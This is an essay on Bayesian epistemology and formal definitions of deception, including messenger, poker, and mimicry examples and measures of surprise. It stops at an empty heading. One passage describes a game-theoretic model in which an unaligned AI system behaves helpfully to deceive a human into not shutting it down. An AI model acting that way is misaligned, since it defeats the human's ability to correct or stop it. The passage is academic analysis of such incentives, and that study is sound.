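# Can an ideal Bayesian reasoner be deceived?

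## The ideal Bayesian reasoner and what it is assumed to have

Bayesian epistemology is the study of how strongly one ought to believe things and how that strength ought to change with new evidence. Traditional epistemologists have mostly studied what human beings know, but the "poster child" of Bayesian epistemology, as Hájek and Lin (2017) put it, is an ideally rational agent. Its opinions fit together perfectly, it remembers everything it has observed, and it never draws a wrong inference. No such agent exists, but philosophers study it for some of the same reasons that physicists study frictionless planes.

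Whether an ideal Bayesian reasoner can be deceived depends a good deal on what the ideal is assumed to include. Most everyday deceptions rely on a mistake by the victim, such as a hasty inference or a forgotten warning, and the ideal reasoner makes no mistakes. Some people therefore expect that an AI system that reasoned nearly perfectly would be very hard to manipulate, but whether they are right depends on the same assumptions.

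### Credence and evidence

A *credence* is the probability that a reasoner gives to a claim. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow is 80% confident that it will rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bayesian Epistemology*, by Hanti Lin, sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept. One, probabilism, concerns credences at a single time. If exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, the credences in them may not be negative and must sum to 1, and the credence in any broader claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where that claim is true. Credences that meet these conditions are *coherent*.

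The best-known argument for coherence is about betting. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, which add up to 1.05 instead of 1. If credences fix the prices at which a person will bet, this person will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket wins, so the person pays $105, gets back $100, and loses $5 whatever happens. Bayesians call such a set of bets a Dutch book. But a person who hates gambling can rationally refuse a bet at any price, so some Bayesians prefer an argument from accuracy. They treat a credence as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. For any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth however things turn out. If we measure distance by squared error, for example, credences of 0.725 and 0.275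 are closer than 0.75 and 0.30 whether the claim is true or false. Coherence guarantees only that no other set of credences is closer to the truth in every case, so coherent credences can still be very far from the truth.

The other norm, *conditionalization*, concerns change over time. When a reasoner learns some evidence E, it drops its credence in every possibility incompatible with E to zero, and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. If it was twice as confident in one surviving possibility as in another, it remains so. In symbols, the new credence in a hypothesis H is the old credence in H given E:

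P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The credence before the evidence is the *prior* and the credence after it is the *posterior*. A line of algebra turns the formula into Bayes's rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

This is useful because it is often easier to say how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than the other way about. The rule is easier still to use with odds, that is, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

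posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the credence unchanged.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the rule with an American chosen at random from those alive on January 1, 2000. The probability that this person died during the year is about 0.0087, or odds of roughly 1 to 114. We then learn that the person was 75 or older. Of those who died that year, 57% were in that age group, compared with about 5.6% of those who lived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. This raises the odds to roughly 1 to 11 and the probability to 0.082. Death is still unlikely despite the strong evidence because its initial probability was so low.

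### What the ideal includes

Coherence and conditionalization are the core of the ideal. It also includes complete memory, though writers do not always mention this. In Grünwald and Halpern's model in *Updating Probabilities*, the agent's state at any moment is the list of everything it has observed so far. They acknowledge that they are ignoring limits of memory and computation, and one of their examples shows how much this leaves out. A computer system has to keep track of which of 100 people have a certain disease. There are 2^100 combinations, far too many to list. The system could instead store every statement it has heard, such as that at least seven people are ill, and check combinations against all of them. With enough statements, storing them may become infeasible and checking may be hard as well, but the ideal reasoner is assumed to do both without effort.

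The ideal reasoner is also logically omniscient. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so a coherent reasoner that assigns it a credence must assign it 1. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts it, "A Bayesian knows the consequences of all of its beliefs". *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how strong this requirement is with the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, which we can settle only by looking at the coin. Or we may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we have not worked it out, which we can settle just by thinking. Probability theory has room only for uncertainty about the coin. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, and a coherent reasoner can never be less sure of a consequence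 than of what implies it. It must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

Real reasoners fall far short of this ideal, and trying to meet it would often be foolish. The philosopher Hacking discussed a puzzle from the statistician L. J. Savage about a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with Bayesian theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In 1915 Einstein worked out that his new theory of gravity entailed a long-known oddity in the orbit of Mercury, and he rightly became more confident in the theory, though he had made no new observation. An ideal reasoner considering the theory could not have gained confidence in this way, because it would have seen the entailment from the start.

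There are proposals for relaxing the requirement but, according to *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022), no agreed solution. Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial one, an algorithm that learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7 when it can't compute the digit efficiently. This is sensible, but the algorithm is a different reasoner from the ideal one.

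The reasoner must also condition on everything it has learned, including how it came to learn it. This requirement is easy to overlook, and it matters more than the others when evidence comes from somebody with a purpose. Grünwald and Halpern illustrate it with an old puzzle. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, are to die, and a does not know which. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. If a conditions only on the fact that b will die, two equally probable cases remain, and his own chance of death seems to fall from 2/3 to 1/2. It would have fallen in the same way if the jailer had named c. This is absurd, since a already knew that the jailer could name one of them.

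Prisoner a has learned that the jailer *said* b, and how much this tells him depends on how the jailer chooses a name. Suppose the jailer tosses a fair coin to pick a name when both b and c are to die. He then says "b" half the time if a is the one to live, and always if c is, so a's chance of death stays at 2/3, as it should. Suppose instead that the jailer avoids naming c whenever he can. Hearing "c" would then tell a that b will live and that he himself will certainly die. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) attributes the wrong answer to conditioning within a set of possibilities too small to represent how the speaker chooses what to say, not to conditioning itself.

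Pruss (2021), in *a defense of probabilistic inconsistency*, makes the same point about everyday testimony. A perfect Bayesian agent who hears something from Alice would update on the fact that she chose to say it, and would already have probabilities for her possible reasons. Pruss thinks this is far too complicated for ordinary people, and he is surely right, but the ideal reasoner does it routinely.

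Philosophers disagree over whether conditionalization should apply only to true propositions, and Rescorla (2016) argues for versions of the rule that allow the proposition learned to be false. A reasoner who hears a lie need not face this problem, because it conditions on the fact that the liar made the statement, which is true even though the statement is false.

### What the ideal leaves out

The ideal reasoner is logically omniscient but may know little about the world. For example, it knows everything that follows from the bridge being open without knowing whether the bridge is open.

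The ideal reasoner also does not need to start from a good prior. Suppose it has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. Coherence and conditionalization do not determine whether it should become more confident that the next one will be black. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology explains, the credence rises with some coherent priors and stays the same or even falls with others. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require a reasoner to spread its credence evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason to do otherwise, a principle that has long been controversial. The ideal as described so far is neutral between these views, so it includes reasoners whose starting opinions most of us would find bizarre.

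A good prior would help the reasoner to be *calibrated*. A reasoner is calibrated if, of the claims to which it gives a credence of 0.3, 30% turn out to be true, and likewise for every other credence. A weather forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day would be calibrated, but would be of no use to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Being an ideal Bayesian reasoner does not guarantee even calibration. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Kadane and Lichtenstein, in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982), add that without such feedback the expectation of calibration holds only under further conditions. But a forecaster can be certain of being calibrated and be wrong. Dawid imagines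 a forecaster who names a temperature each day that he thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Over many days, 80% of the maxima exceed his forecasts. An observer would say that he guesses low, but he cannot coherently agree, because he believes each forecast already takes full account of all the earlier misses.

Finally, the reasoner has no control over which evidence arrives. Conditionalization is a rule for responding to what one has learned, and someone else may decide what the reasoner learns.

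### The messenger and the bridge

For example, suppose a reasoner wants to know whether a bridge is open or closed, and starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. A messenger arrives with a report. Honest messengers have looked at the bridge and report its state correctly 90% of the time, whether it is open or closed. One messenger in five is an enemy agent, who always says "open". Agents are equally common whether the bridge is open or closed, and the reasoner cannot tell them apart from honest messengers. The reasoner knows all of this, and the figures are correct.

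This messenger says "open". If the bridge is open, an honest messenger says so with probability 0.9 and an agent says so for certain, which gives

P("open" | open) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92

If the bridge is closed, an honest messenger says "open" only by mistake, with probability 0.1, while an agent says it as before:

P("open" | closed) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28

The likelihood ratio is 0.92 / 0.28, or about 3.3. The prior odds were even, so the posterior odds are also about 3.3 to 1, and the credence that the bridge is open rises from 0.5 to about 0.77.

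The ideal reasoner raises its credence that the bridge is open only to 0.77 because it allows for the agents. A reasoner that had never heard of the agents would have moved to 0.9, and one that took the messenger's word as fact would have moved to 1. The ideal reasoner's credence that this messenger is an agent also rises, from 0.2 to one third, because agents say "open" more often than honest messengers do. If the report had been "closed", the reasoner would have known that the messenger was not an agent, because agents never say that, and its credence that the bridge is open would have dropped to 0.1.

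It may help to picture a thousand such messengers, with the bridge open for half of them.

| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest messenger says "open" | 360 | 40 |
| Honest messenger says "closed" | 40 | 360 |
| Enemy agent says "open" | 100 | 100 |

The reasoner hears "open" 600 times, and the bridge is open in 460 of those cases, about 77%, so its credence is calibrated. No other credence based on the same report would do better over the whole run.

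But the reasoner has to act on a single report. Suppose that the bridge is closed and the messenger was an agent, as happens 100 times in the thousand. The reasoner's credence in the truth was one half before the messenger came, and is now less than a quarter. It has been *misled*, in the sense that evidence has moved its credences further from the truth, even though it made no mistake in its inference. In another 40 cases, the bridge is closed and an honest messenger mistakenly reports that it is open, which moves the reasoner's credences by the same amount. The agent, unlike the honest messenger, said "open" because the enemy wanted the reasoner to believe it. Did the enemy fool the reasoner, even though it knew that one messenger in five was an agent and had already taken this into account?

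## What counts as being deceived

Whether the enemy fooled the reasoner at the bridge depends on what counts as deception. Philosophers, biologists and economists have tried to define it, and they disagree most about cases like this one, where the receiver reasons perfectly and knows how often senders lie.

### False beliefs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing another person to have a false belief, while knowing or believing that it is false. "Deceive" is therefore a success verb, unlike "lie", since a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but deceives no one. Deception also doesn't require a false statement. A man who wants to catch a thief can pack a bag to make the thief believe he is leaving on holiday. Or suppose Pavel truthfully tells the suspicious Trofim that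 he is going to Pinsk, hoping that Trofim will take this for a lie and conclude that he is going to Minsk. If Trofim does so, Pavel has deceived him.

Philosophers have proposed several revisions to this definition. Some would drop the condition that the deceiver thinks the belief false. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous, on their view he has deceived her. Others would also count keeping someone in a false belief that he would otherwise have lost. Still others would require the deceiver to work through evidence, since a surgeon who implanted a false belief by operating on someone's brain would not have deceived the patient. This last condition makes sense for an ideal reasoner, because reasoning well would not prevent a surgeon from implanting a belief.

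Deception is hard to define for an ideal reasoner mainly because the reasoner has credences, and it is unclear when a credence amounts to a belief. If believing something means being certain of it, the reasoner is almost impossible to deceive. As long as its prior gave the truth a nonzero probability, no finite amount of true evidence can reduce its credence in the truth to zero. If believing something means having a credence above some threshold, deception becomes possible again, but the threshold is arbitrary. With a threshold of 0.9, an enemy who raised the reasoner's credence in a falsehood from 0.5 to 0.89 would not count as having deceived it.

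People also act when their confidence falls well short of belief. Fallis and Lewis's *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* gives the example of a big bet at poker. The bet may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, but it may create enough doubt to make him fold.

### Misleading signals

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms defined deception without referring to beliefs or intentions, so that the definition could apply to insects and even bacteria. In his sender-receiver games, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses what to do. Skyrms calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender also sends it systematically and benefits to the receiver's detriment. This benefit replaces the intention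 in the traditional definition. The receiver's error is not accidental, because learning or natural selection will keep the signal in use if misleading the receiver benefits the sender.

Fallis and Lewis like the general idea but think Skyrms got the details wrong. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and a passer-by turns over the third cup and finds nothing. The passer-by's credences move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), which is clearly an improvement. But one of the two remaining cups is also empty, and the probability that the ball is under it has risen, so on Skyrms's definition the passer-by has been misled. Two "misleading" signals in a row can even leave the receiver better informed about every state. Suppose the first of three states is the true one. A move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) raises the probability of the second state, which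 is false, and a further move to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) raises the probability of the third, which is also false. Over the two steps, however, the probability of the true state rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the probability of each false state falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

Fallis and Lewis therefore propose that a signal is misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Philosophers have not settled whether to measure accuracy by squared error, by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true state, or in some other way. Turning over the cup makes the passer-by's probabilities more accurate on all the proposed measures. When there are only two states, a signal that lowers accuracy on one measure lowers it on all of them, because any probability taken from the true state goes to the only false one.

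Fallis and Lewis have two further objections to Skyrms's definition. The first is to how Skyrms judges whether the sender benefits, which is by comparison with how it would have done if the receiver had known the truth. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, where full disclosure would have earned it 0 and an uninformative signal 12. The sender benefits by Skyrms's standard, but nothing would keep it sending the misleading signal, so the receiver's error may well be an accident. Fallis and Lewis argue that the benefit must explain why the sender keeps sending the signal. One such explanation is that the signal belongs to an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing only its own. Second, they would drop the condition that the receiver loses, because white lies told to spare someone embarrassment are still deceptions.

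Under Fallis and Lewis's own definition, a well-informed receiver can still be deceived. In another of their games, three states are equally probable, and the receiver knows the sender's strategy and responds to it as well as possible. When the second state is true, one of the signals lowers the receiver's probability for that state from 1/3 to 2/9. The sender does as well as it possibly can with this strategy, so Fallis and Lewis count the signal as deceptive.

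Other critics doubt that Skyrms's receivers are victims at all. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that Skyrms's definition counts individual signals as deceptive even when they belong to an arrangement that serves both parties equally well. Skyrms had also used one of his games to argue, against Kant, that a sender could deceive with every signal it sent. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, replies that the receivers in this game are only less well informed than they could have been. He accepts that this is deception in a broader sense, which the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan had defended.

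### What else the sender could have said

The economist Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, builds his definition on exactly this comparison with how well informed the receiver could have been. Write μ(θ | m) for the credence that the receiver gives to state θ after message m. If θ is the true state, m is deceptive when the sender could have sent some other message n, with μ(θ | n) greater than 0, such that

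μ(· | m) = p × μ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of credences that gives the truth no chance at all. In other words, the credences after m are the credences after n mixed with something completely wrong. Sobel shows that this amounts to a condition on odds: after m, the odds of the truth against each rival are no better than they would have been after n, and against at least one rival they are worse.

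His simplest case has two states, 0 and 1. Let each have a prior of 1/2. In state 1 the sender always says B. In state 0 it says B half the time and A the other half. The receiver knows all this. On hearing B, its credence in state 0 is

P(0 | B) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

Over 400 rounds the receiver will hear B about 300 times, and the state will be 0 in about 100 of these, so its credence of 1/3 in state 0 is statistically correct. But in each of those 100 rounds the sender could have said A, which would have made the receiver certain of the truth, so the sender has deceived it by Sobel's definition. (In the formula, n is A, p is 1/3, and ρ puts all its weight on state 1.) Fallis and Lewis would also call B misleading, since the receiver's credence in the truth has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3.

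Lying less often would make each lie more effective. If the sender said B in state 0 only one time in 99, the receiver would have good reason to trust B, and when the sender did lie, the receiver would give the truth a credence of 1/100.

A simple form of poker has the same numbers. Let state 1 be a strong hand and state 0 a weak one, let A be a check, and let B be a bet of $100 into a pot of $100. The opponent, whose hand beats only the weak one, must risk $100 to win $200, so calling breaks even when a third of the bets are bluffs. A player who always bets a strong hand and bluffs with half of the weak ones therefore leaves the opponent indifferent between calling and folding. Even if the opponent knows this strategy perfectly, he can't tell whether a particular bet is a bluff, and each time he folds to a weak hand he gives up a pot he would have won.

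The traditional definition does not clearly cover this bluff, because it is doubtful whether someone with a credence of 2/3 that the hand is strong believes that it is. The definitions from Skyrms, Fallis and Lewis, and Sobel can all count it as deception. It isn't a lie, though, since a bet has no agreed meaning. Sobel defines a bluff as a deceptive move that the player would not have made if the opponent had known the truth, and he notes that bluffing is consistent with rational play on both sides.

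Sobel considered using the receiver's prior as the baseline, as Skyrms and Fallis and Lewis do, but rejected it, partly because a sender could then be in a situation where anything it said would deceive the receiver. Under his own definition, a sender can always avoid deceiving, and a receiver whose credences never respond to messages cannot be deceived. However, the definition also counts much ordinary reticence as deception. A seller who reveals half of what he knows improves on the buyer's prior, but Sobel counts this as deceptive if the seller could have revealed everything.

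### Deception without beliefs

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an incentive to deceive in terms of decisions rather than credences, because people disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions. Under this definition, a sender at an equilibrium has an incentive to deceive a target about a variable if it has an incentive to influence the target's decision, it would have no such incentive if the target observed the variable, and observing the variable would change the target's decision.

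In the main example, a human must decide whether to shut down an AI system that is equally likely to be aligned with her preferences or not. At equilibrium, both kinds of system behave helpfully, and she leaves the system running. If she could observe that it was unaligned, she would shut it down however it behaved. An unaligned system therefore has an incentive to deceive her about which kind it is.

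This definition implies that nobody can deceive an agent about a variable the agent observes. The definition compares the actual game with one in which the target also observes the variable. If the target already observes it, the two games are the same. The sender therefore cannot have an incentive to influence the target in one game but not the other, so it has no incentive to deceive. Ward and colleagues also prove that observing the variable never makes the target worse off, provided that everyone else's strategy stays the same and that observing does not itself affect the target's utility.

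Nobody can deceive an ideal reasoner about what it observes, such as a message or an instrument reading, but the enemy can still deceive it about the bridge. The definition is very broad, since it can count a case as deception even when no credence changes. For example, both kinds of AI system behave alike, so the human learns nothing from the helpfulness and her credence stays at one half. Fallis and Lewis would say that nobody has misled her.

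*Formalizing Deception*, an online essay, puts even more emphasis on decisions. In its example, a police officer questioning a suspect has an all-knowing ally who shares her goals. An observation counts as deceptive if the ally would rather she had never made it. This has strange results. If an innocent suspect was the last person seen with the victim, a true and honest report of that fact may count as deceptive. If he invents an alibi and the officer rightly lets him go because of it, the false alibi does not count as deceptive. The definition covers evidence that leads to bad decisions, regardless of who produced it or why, so it fits being misled better than being deceived.

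| Definition | What happens to the receiver | Compared with | The sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Acquires a false belief | No comparison | Intends it |
| Skyrms | Gives less credence to the truth or more to a falsehood | Credences before the signal | Benefits at the receiver's expense |
| Fallis and Lewis | Has less accurate credences overall | Credences before the signal | Benefits in a way that explains the signal |
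| Sobel | Has credences further from the truth | Credences after another available message | Need not benefit |
| Ward and colleagues | Decides differently | Decision after observing the truth | Has an incentive at equilibrium |

### Mimicry

Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, an online essay on signaling, works through a similar case with made-up species and numbers. Before any signal, a male's credence is 1/3 that a mate is in the area, 1/6 that a predator is, and 1/2 that neither is. At first only mates flash, so a male who sees a flash becomes certain that a mate is there. When the first predator learns to imitate the flash, the male who sees it is just as certain, and his credence that a predator is there drops from 1/6 to 0. Skyrms, Fallis and Lewis, and Sobel can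 all call this deception.

But suppose that predators have been flashing for so long that the males have fully adapted. A flash now rules out only an empty area, just as turning over an empty cup rules out only that cup. The male's credences become 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. If a predator is there, his credence in the truth has doubled. Fallis and Lewis accepted in their first paper that the predator's signal is then neither misleading nor deceptive, though they agreed that it is sneaky. The signal is still deceptive by Skyrms's definition, because the probability of a mate has also risen.

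On Sobel's definition, whether the flash is deceptive depends on what other signals the predator can give. If it can only flash or stay dark, the flash is not deceptive, because staying dark would have led the male to believe that nobody was there, which is further from the truth. If it can also give a signal unique to its own species, the flash is deceptive, because that signal would have revealed the predator. It seems odd that the same flash, with the same effect on the male, should count as deceptive only when the predator has another signal that it never uses on him.

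Many people have found it hard to accept that the textbook example of animal deception is not deception. Fallis and Lewis (2021), in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, changed their minds and offered a new account of what signals mean on which mimicry does mislead and deceive. Skyrms and the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett had suggested fixing a signal's meaning by the cases in which sender and receiver have a common interest. Real mates and males both want the signal to be understood, so it means "mate here", and it is false when a predator sends it. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, similarly deny that the signal means "either a mate or a predator". They hold that a trait is deceptive if its function is to partly copy a model and thereby cause in the receiver the state the model would have caused, but with false content. They distinguish this from hiding the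 truth. Monarch and viceroy butterflies resemble each other and both taste bad, so a bird that can't tell them apart lacks a fact but has not been deceived.

These accounts explain why we call the flash a mating signal and not a signal for "mate, with probability two thirds". They are less useful for working out whether the receiver can protect itself. An ideal reasoner in the male's place would know the conventional meaning of the flash and how often predators abuse it, and would hold credences of 2/3 in a mate and 1/3 in a predator. It would then fly towards the flash if the chance of a mate was worth the risk, and would sometimes be eaten. The predator is better described as *steering* the reasoner. It gets the reasoner to act as it wishes by controlling the evidence, without having to move the reasoner's credences away from the truth.

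### Lies that everyone expects

Sellers exaggerate the quality of their products, and professors exaggerate the abilities of their students. Suppose every professor calls an average student "good" and a good student "outstanding", and every reader knows this. Readers will then take "good" to mean average and "outstanding" to mean good. Sobel calls such statements lies, because they are false in their accepted meaning, but not deceptive, because readers form accurate beliefs.

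Philosophers disagree about whether a statement that everyone knows to be false is a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jennifer Saul's example of citizens of a totalitarian state who must repeat official falsehoods that nobody believes. Saul thinks it somewhat reasonable to say that these are not genuine lies. Roy Sorensen holds that people can tell bald-faced lies without any hope of being believed. His examples include a doctor in an Iraqi hospital who tells a journalist that he sees no uniforms, although uniformed patients are in plain view. Nobody in these examples is deceived, whether or not the statements are lies.

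On one view, any lie stops deceiving once people allow for it. An executive quoted in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* asked, "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?" Sobel reports that the economists Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani take a similar position. They define deception as causing false beliefs and exploiting them, and they count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior information and the strategies that people really follow. A receiver who knows the sender's strategy and updates correctly can't have a false belief in this sense. A good argument for this view is that if a message means whatever it makes probable, then message B in Sobel's example means "state 1 with probability 2/3", which is true. It would be odd to call someone deceived when he has drawn exactly the right conclusion from what he heard.

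A reader of the essay replied with a counterexample. Suppose that 98% of people always tell the truth, half of them good and half of them evil, and that the remaining 2% are evil and lie. Someone asks a stranger, "Are you good?" and the stranger says yes. Everybody knows the percentages, so the asker fully expects the liars to say yes. The asker's credence that the stranger is good still rises from 49% to 49/51, or about 96%. If the stranger is one of the liars, he has made the asker more confident in something false, as he intended.

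Another reader's example is harder for Fallis and Lewis. A seeker is looking for something that is equally likely to be to the north, south, east or west. Two thirds of the witnesses want to help and tell the truth. The others want to hinder the search as much as possible, so they name the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's credence in south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, but its credence in north also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3, because east and west have been ruled out. The seeker's credences are now more accurate by the logarithmic measure, but less accurate by squared error, which rises from 0.75 to about 0.89 when summed over the four directions. Fallis and Lewis don't choose between these measures, so their definition doesn't settle whether the witness misled the seeker. By Sobel's definition the witness did, because saying "north" would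 have left the seeker with a higher credence in the truth.

Those who say that an expected lie can still deceive seem to have the stronger argument. Expecting lies fully protects the receiver only when it can work out the truth from the message, as readers of inflated references can. When liars and honest senders use the same words, the receiver can know how common each kind is but not which kind it has met. It is then natural to say that a liar deceives the receiver by moving its credences further from the truth, if the liar intends this or gains from it. This is close to Fallis and Lewis's definition, but it accepts intention as an alternative to benefit. By this standard, the enemy at the bridge deceived the reasoner, even though the reasoner had made no mistake.

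### Four meanings of "unfoolable"

Someone who says that an ideal reasoner can't be fooled could mean any of four things:

1. It never holds a false belief.
2. No message ever misleads it.
3. By its own probabilities, it never expects messages to mislead it on average.
4. By its own probabilities, it never expects to be worse off for having listened.

A reasoner that has to form opinions before it has all the facts can't be expected to avoid every false belief. Someone who is 99% sure of each of a thousand unrelated claims should expect about ten of them to be false, even if no one has deceived them.

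The reasoner also can't count on never being misled by a message. In Sobel's two-state case, the sender misleads it in about 100 of 400 rounds. Honest but fallible sources, like the mistaken messengers at the bridge, would sometimes mislead it too. The reasoner could avoid this by ignoring every source that might be wrong, but it would then learn very little.

The receiver can still expect the message to bring it closer to the truth on average, even though it also expects to be misled a quarter of the time. In the two-state case, its credence in the true state is 1/2 before the message arrives. Afterwards, that credence is 1 in the 100 rounds when it hears A, 2/3 in the 200 rounds when it hears B in state 1, and 1/3 in the 100 rounds when the sender lies, for an average of 2/3. But this expectation is reliable only if the receiver is right about how the sender behaves. If the sender has begun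 to say B every time and the receiver hasn't realized, the average squared error of the receiver's credence in state 0 will be about 0.28. It would have been 0.25 if the receiver had ignored the sender and stayed at 1/2.

The claim that a receiver should expect to be no worse off for listening is about its decisions. Suppose the receiver wins $100 whenever it names the state correctly. Without the messages, it would be right half the time and expect to win $50 a round. If it answers 0 when it hears A and 1 when it hears B, it is right in 300 rounds out of 400 and expects to win $75 a round. So it should be willing to pay up to $25 a round to keep listening to a sender that lies in one round out of four.

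## The difference between surprise and deception

People often uncover a fraud because something about it strikes them as odd. But even a perfect reasoner, which would notice every oddity, could miss a deception, because a lie may be exactly what it expected to hear. Surprise also doesn't prove deception, since a surprising report may be true.

### Two measures of surprise

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise, most of them from research on the brain. In its opening example, someone opens the curtains after a forecast of warm sunshine and finds the street covered in snow. This person may be surprised because snow was improbable, or because they must now trust the forecast less. Each explanation corresponds to a different definition of surprise.

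*Surprisal*, or Shannon surprise, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reasoner gave to what happened:

surprisal of E = −log₂ P(E)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and an event with probability 1 has 0 bits.

*Bayesian surprise* measures how much the event changes the reasoner's credences. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define it as the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

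Bayesian surprise of E = sum over all H of P(H | E) × log₂ [P(H | E) / P(H)]

To calculate Bayesian surprise, we take the logarithm of the factor by which each hypothesis's credence has changed, then average these logarithms, weighted by the posterior credences. Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of the credence in a single hypothesis. If the evidence changes no credences, the Bayesian surprise is zero, however improbable the evidence was.

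Suppose we flip a coin twenty times and write down the results in order. Any particular sequence from a fair coin has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, so whatever we write down has a surprisal of 20 bits. But if we were already certain that the coin was fair, we have learned nothing about it, so the Bayesian surprise is zero.

Now suppose we had given the coin a 1 in 1,000 chance of having two heads. An ordinary mix of heads and tails still has a surprisal of 20 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is only about 0.001 bits, because it only rules out a two-headed coin that we hardly believed in. Twenty heads in a row has a surprisal of just 10 bits, because the possibility of a two-headed coin makes this sequence much more probable than any other. But it raises our credence in the two-headed coin from 0.001 to 0.999, a Bayesian surprise of 9.9 bits. The two measures therefore rank the sequences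 in opposite orders, and Bayesian surprise is closer to what most people mean by "surprise".

*Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* discusses another example, television static, as the "snow-screen paradox". Each new frame of random dots is extremely improbable, but a viewer who has realized that the set is showing static learns nothing more from it. Itti and Baldi tested their measure of surprise by tracking the eyes of eight people as they watched television clips and video games. They found that 72% of gaze shifts went to places more surprising than average, and their measure predicted the shifts better than five alternatives, including one that looked for outliers. So surprise seems to direct human attention, at least when people are watching a screen.

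### Surprised, deceived, both or neither

Surprise and deception can occur together or separately. The snow in the street surprises the person at the window, but nobody has deceived them. Someone who sets off a fire alarm to empty a quiet building surprises and deceives the people inside. An honest messenger who correctly reports that the bridge is open deceives nobody and surprises the reasoner little, if at all. An enemy agent who says "open" when the bridge is closed deceives the reasoner, but the reasoner hears the same word, so the lie is no more surprising than a true report would have been.

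Before the messenger spoke, the reasoner expected to hear "open" with probability 0.6 and "closed" with probability 0.4. The reports would surprise it by these amounts, counting only its credences about the bridge in the last column:

| Report | Credence that the bridge is open afterwards | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Open" | 0.77 | 0.74 bits | 0.22 bits |
| "Closed" | 0.10 | 1.32 bits | 0.53 bits |

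When the bridge is closed, the enemy's lie is therefore less surprising than the truth on both measures. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) defines Bayesian surprise with the divergence reversed, from prior to posterior, which would give 0.24 bits for "open" and 0.74 for "closed", so the lie would still be less surprising.

A reasoner that distrusted surprising reports would do badly here, because it would become suspicious on hearing "closed", the one report that no enemy agent ever makes. Liars often have an advantage over such a reasoner outside this example too, because they can choose a story that the listener already half expects, while an honest witness has to report whatever happened.

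If the reasoner goes to the bridge and finds it closed, that discovery has a surprisal of 2.1 bits, compared with 1 bit if the reasoner had never met the messenger. The lie causes this extra surprise only if the reasoner later learns the truth, which may be too late to act on it.

### Surprise as an alarm

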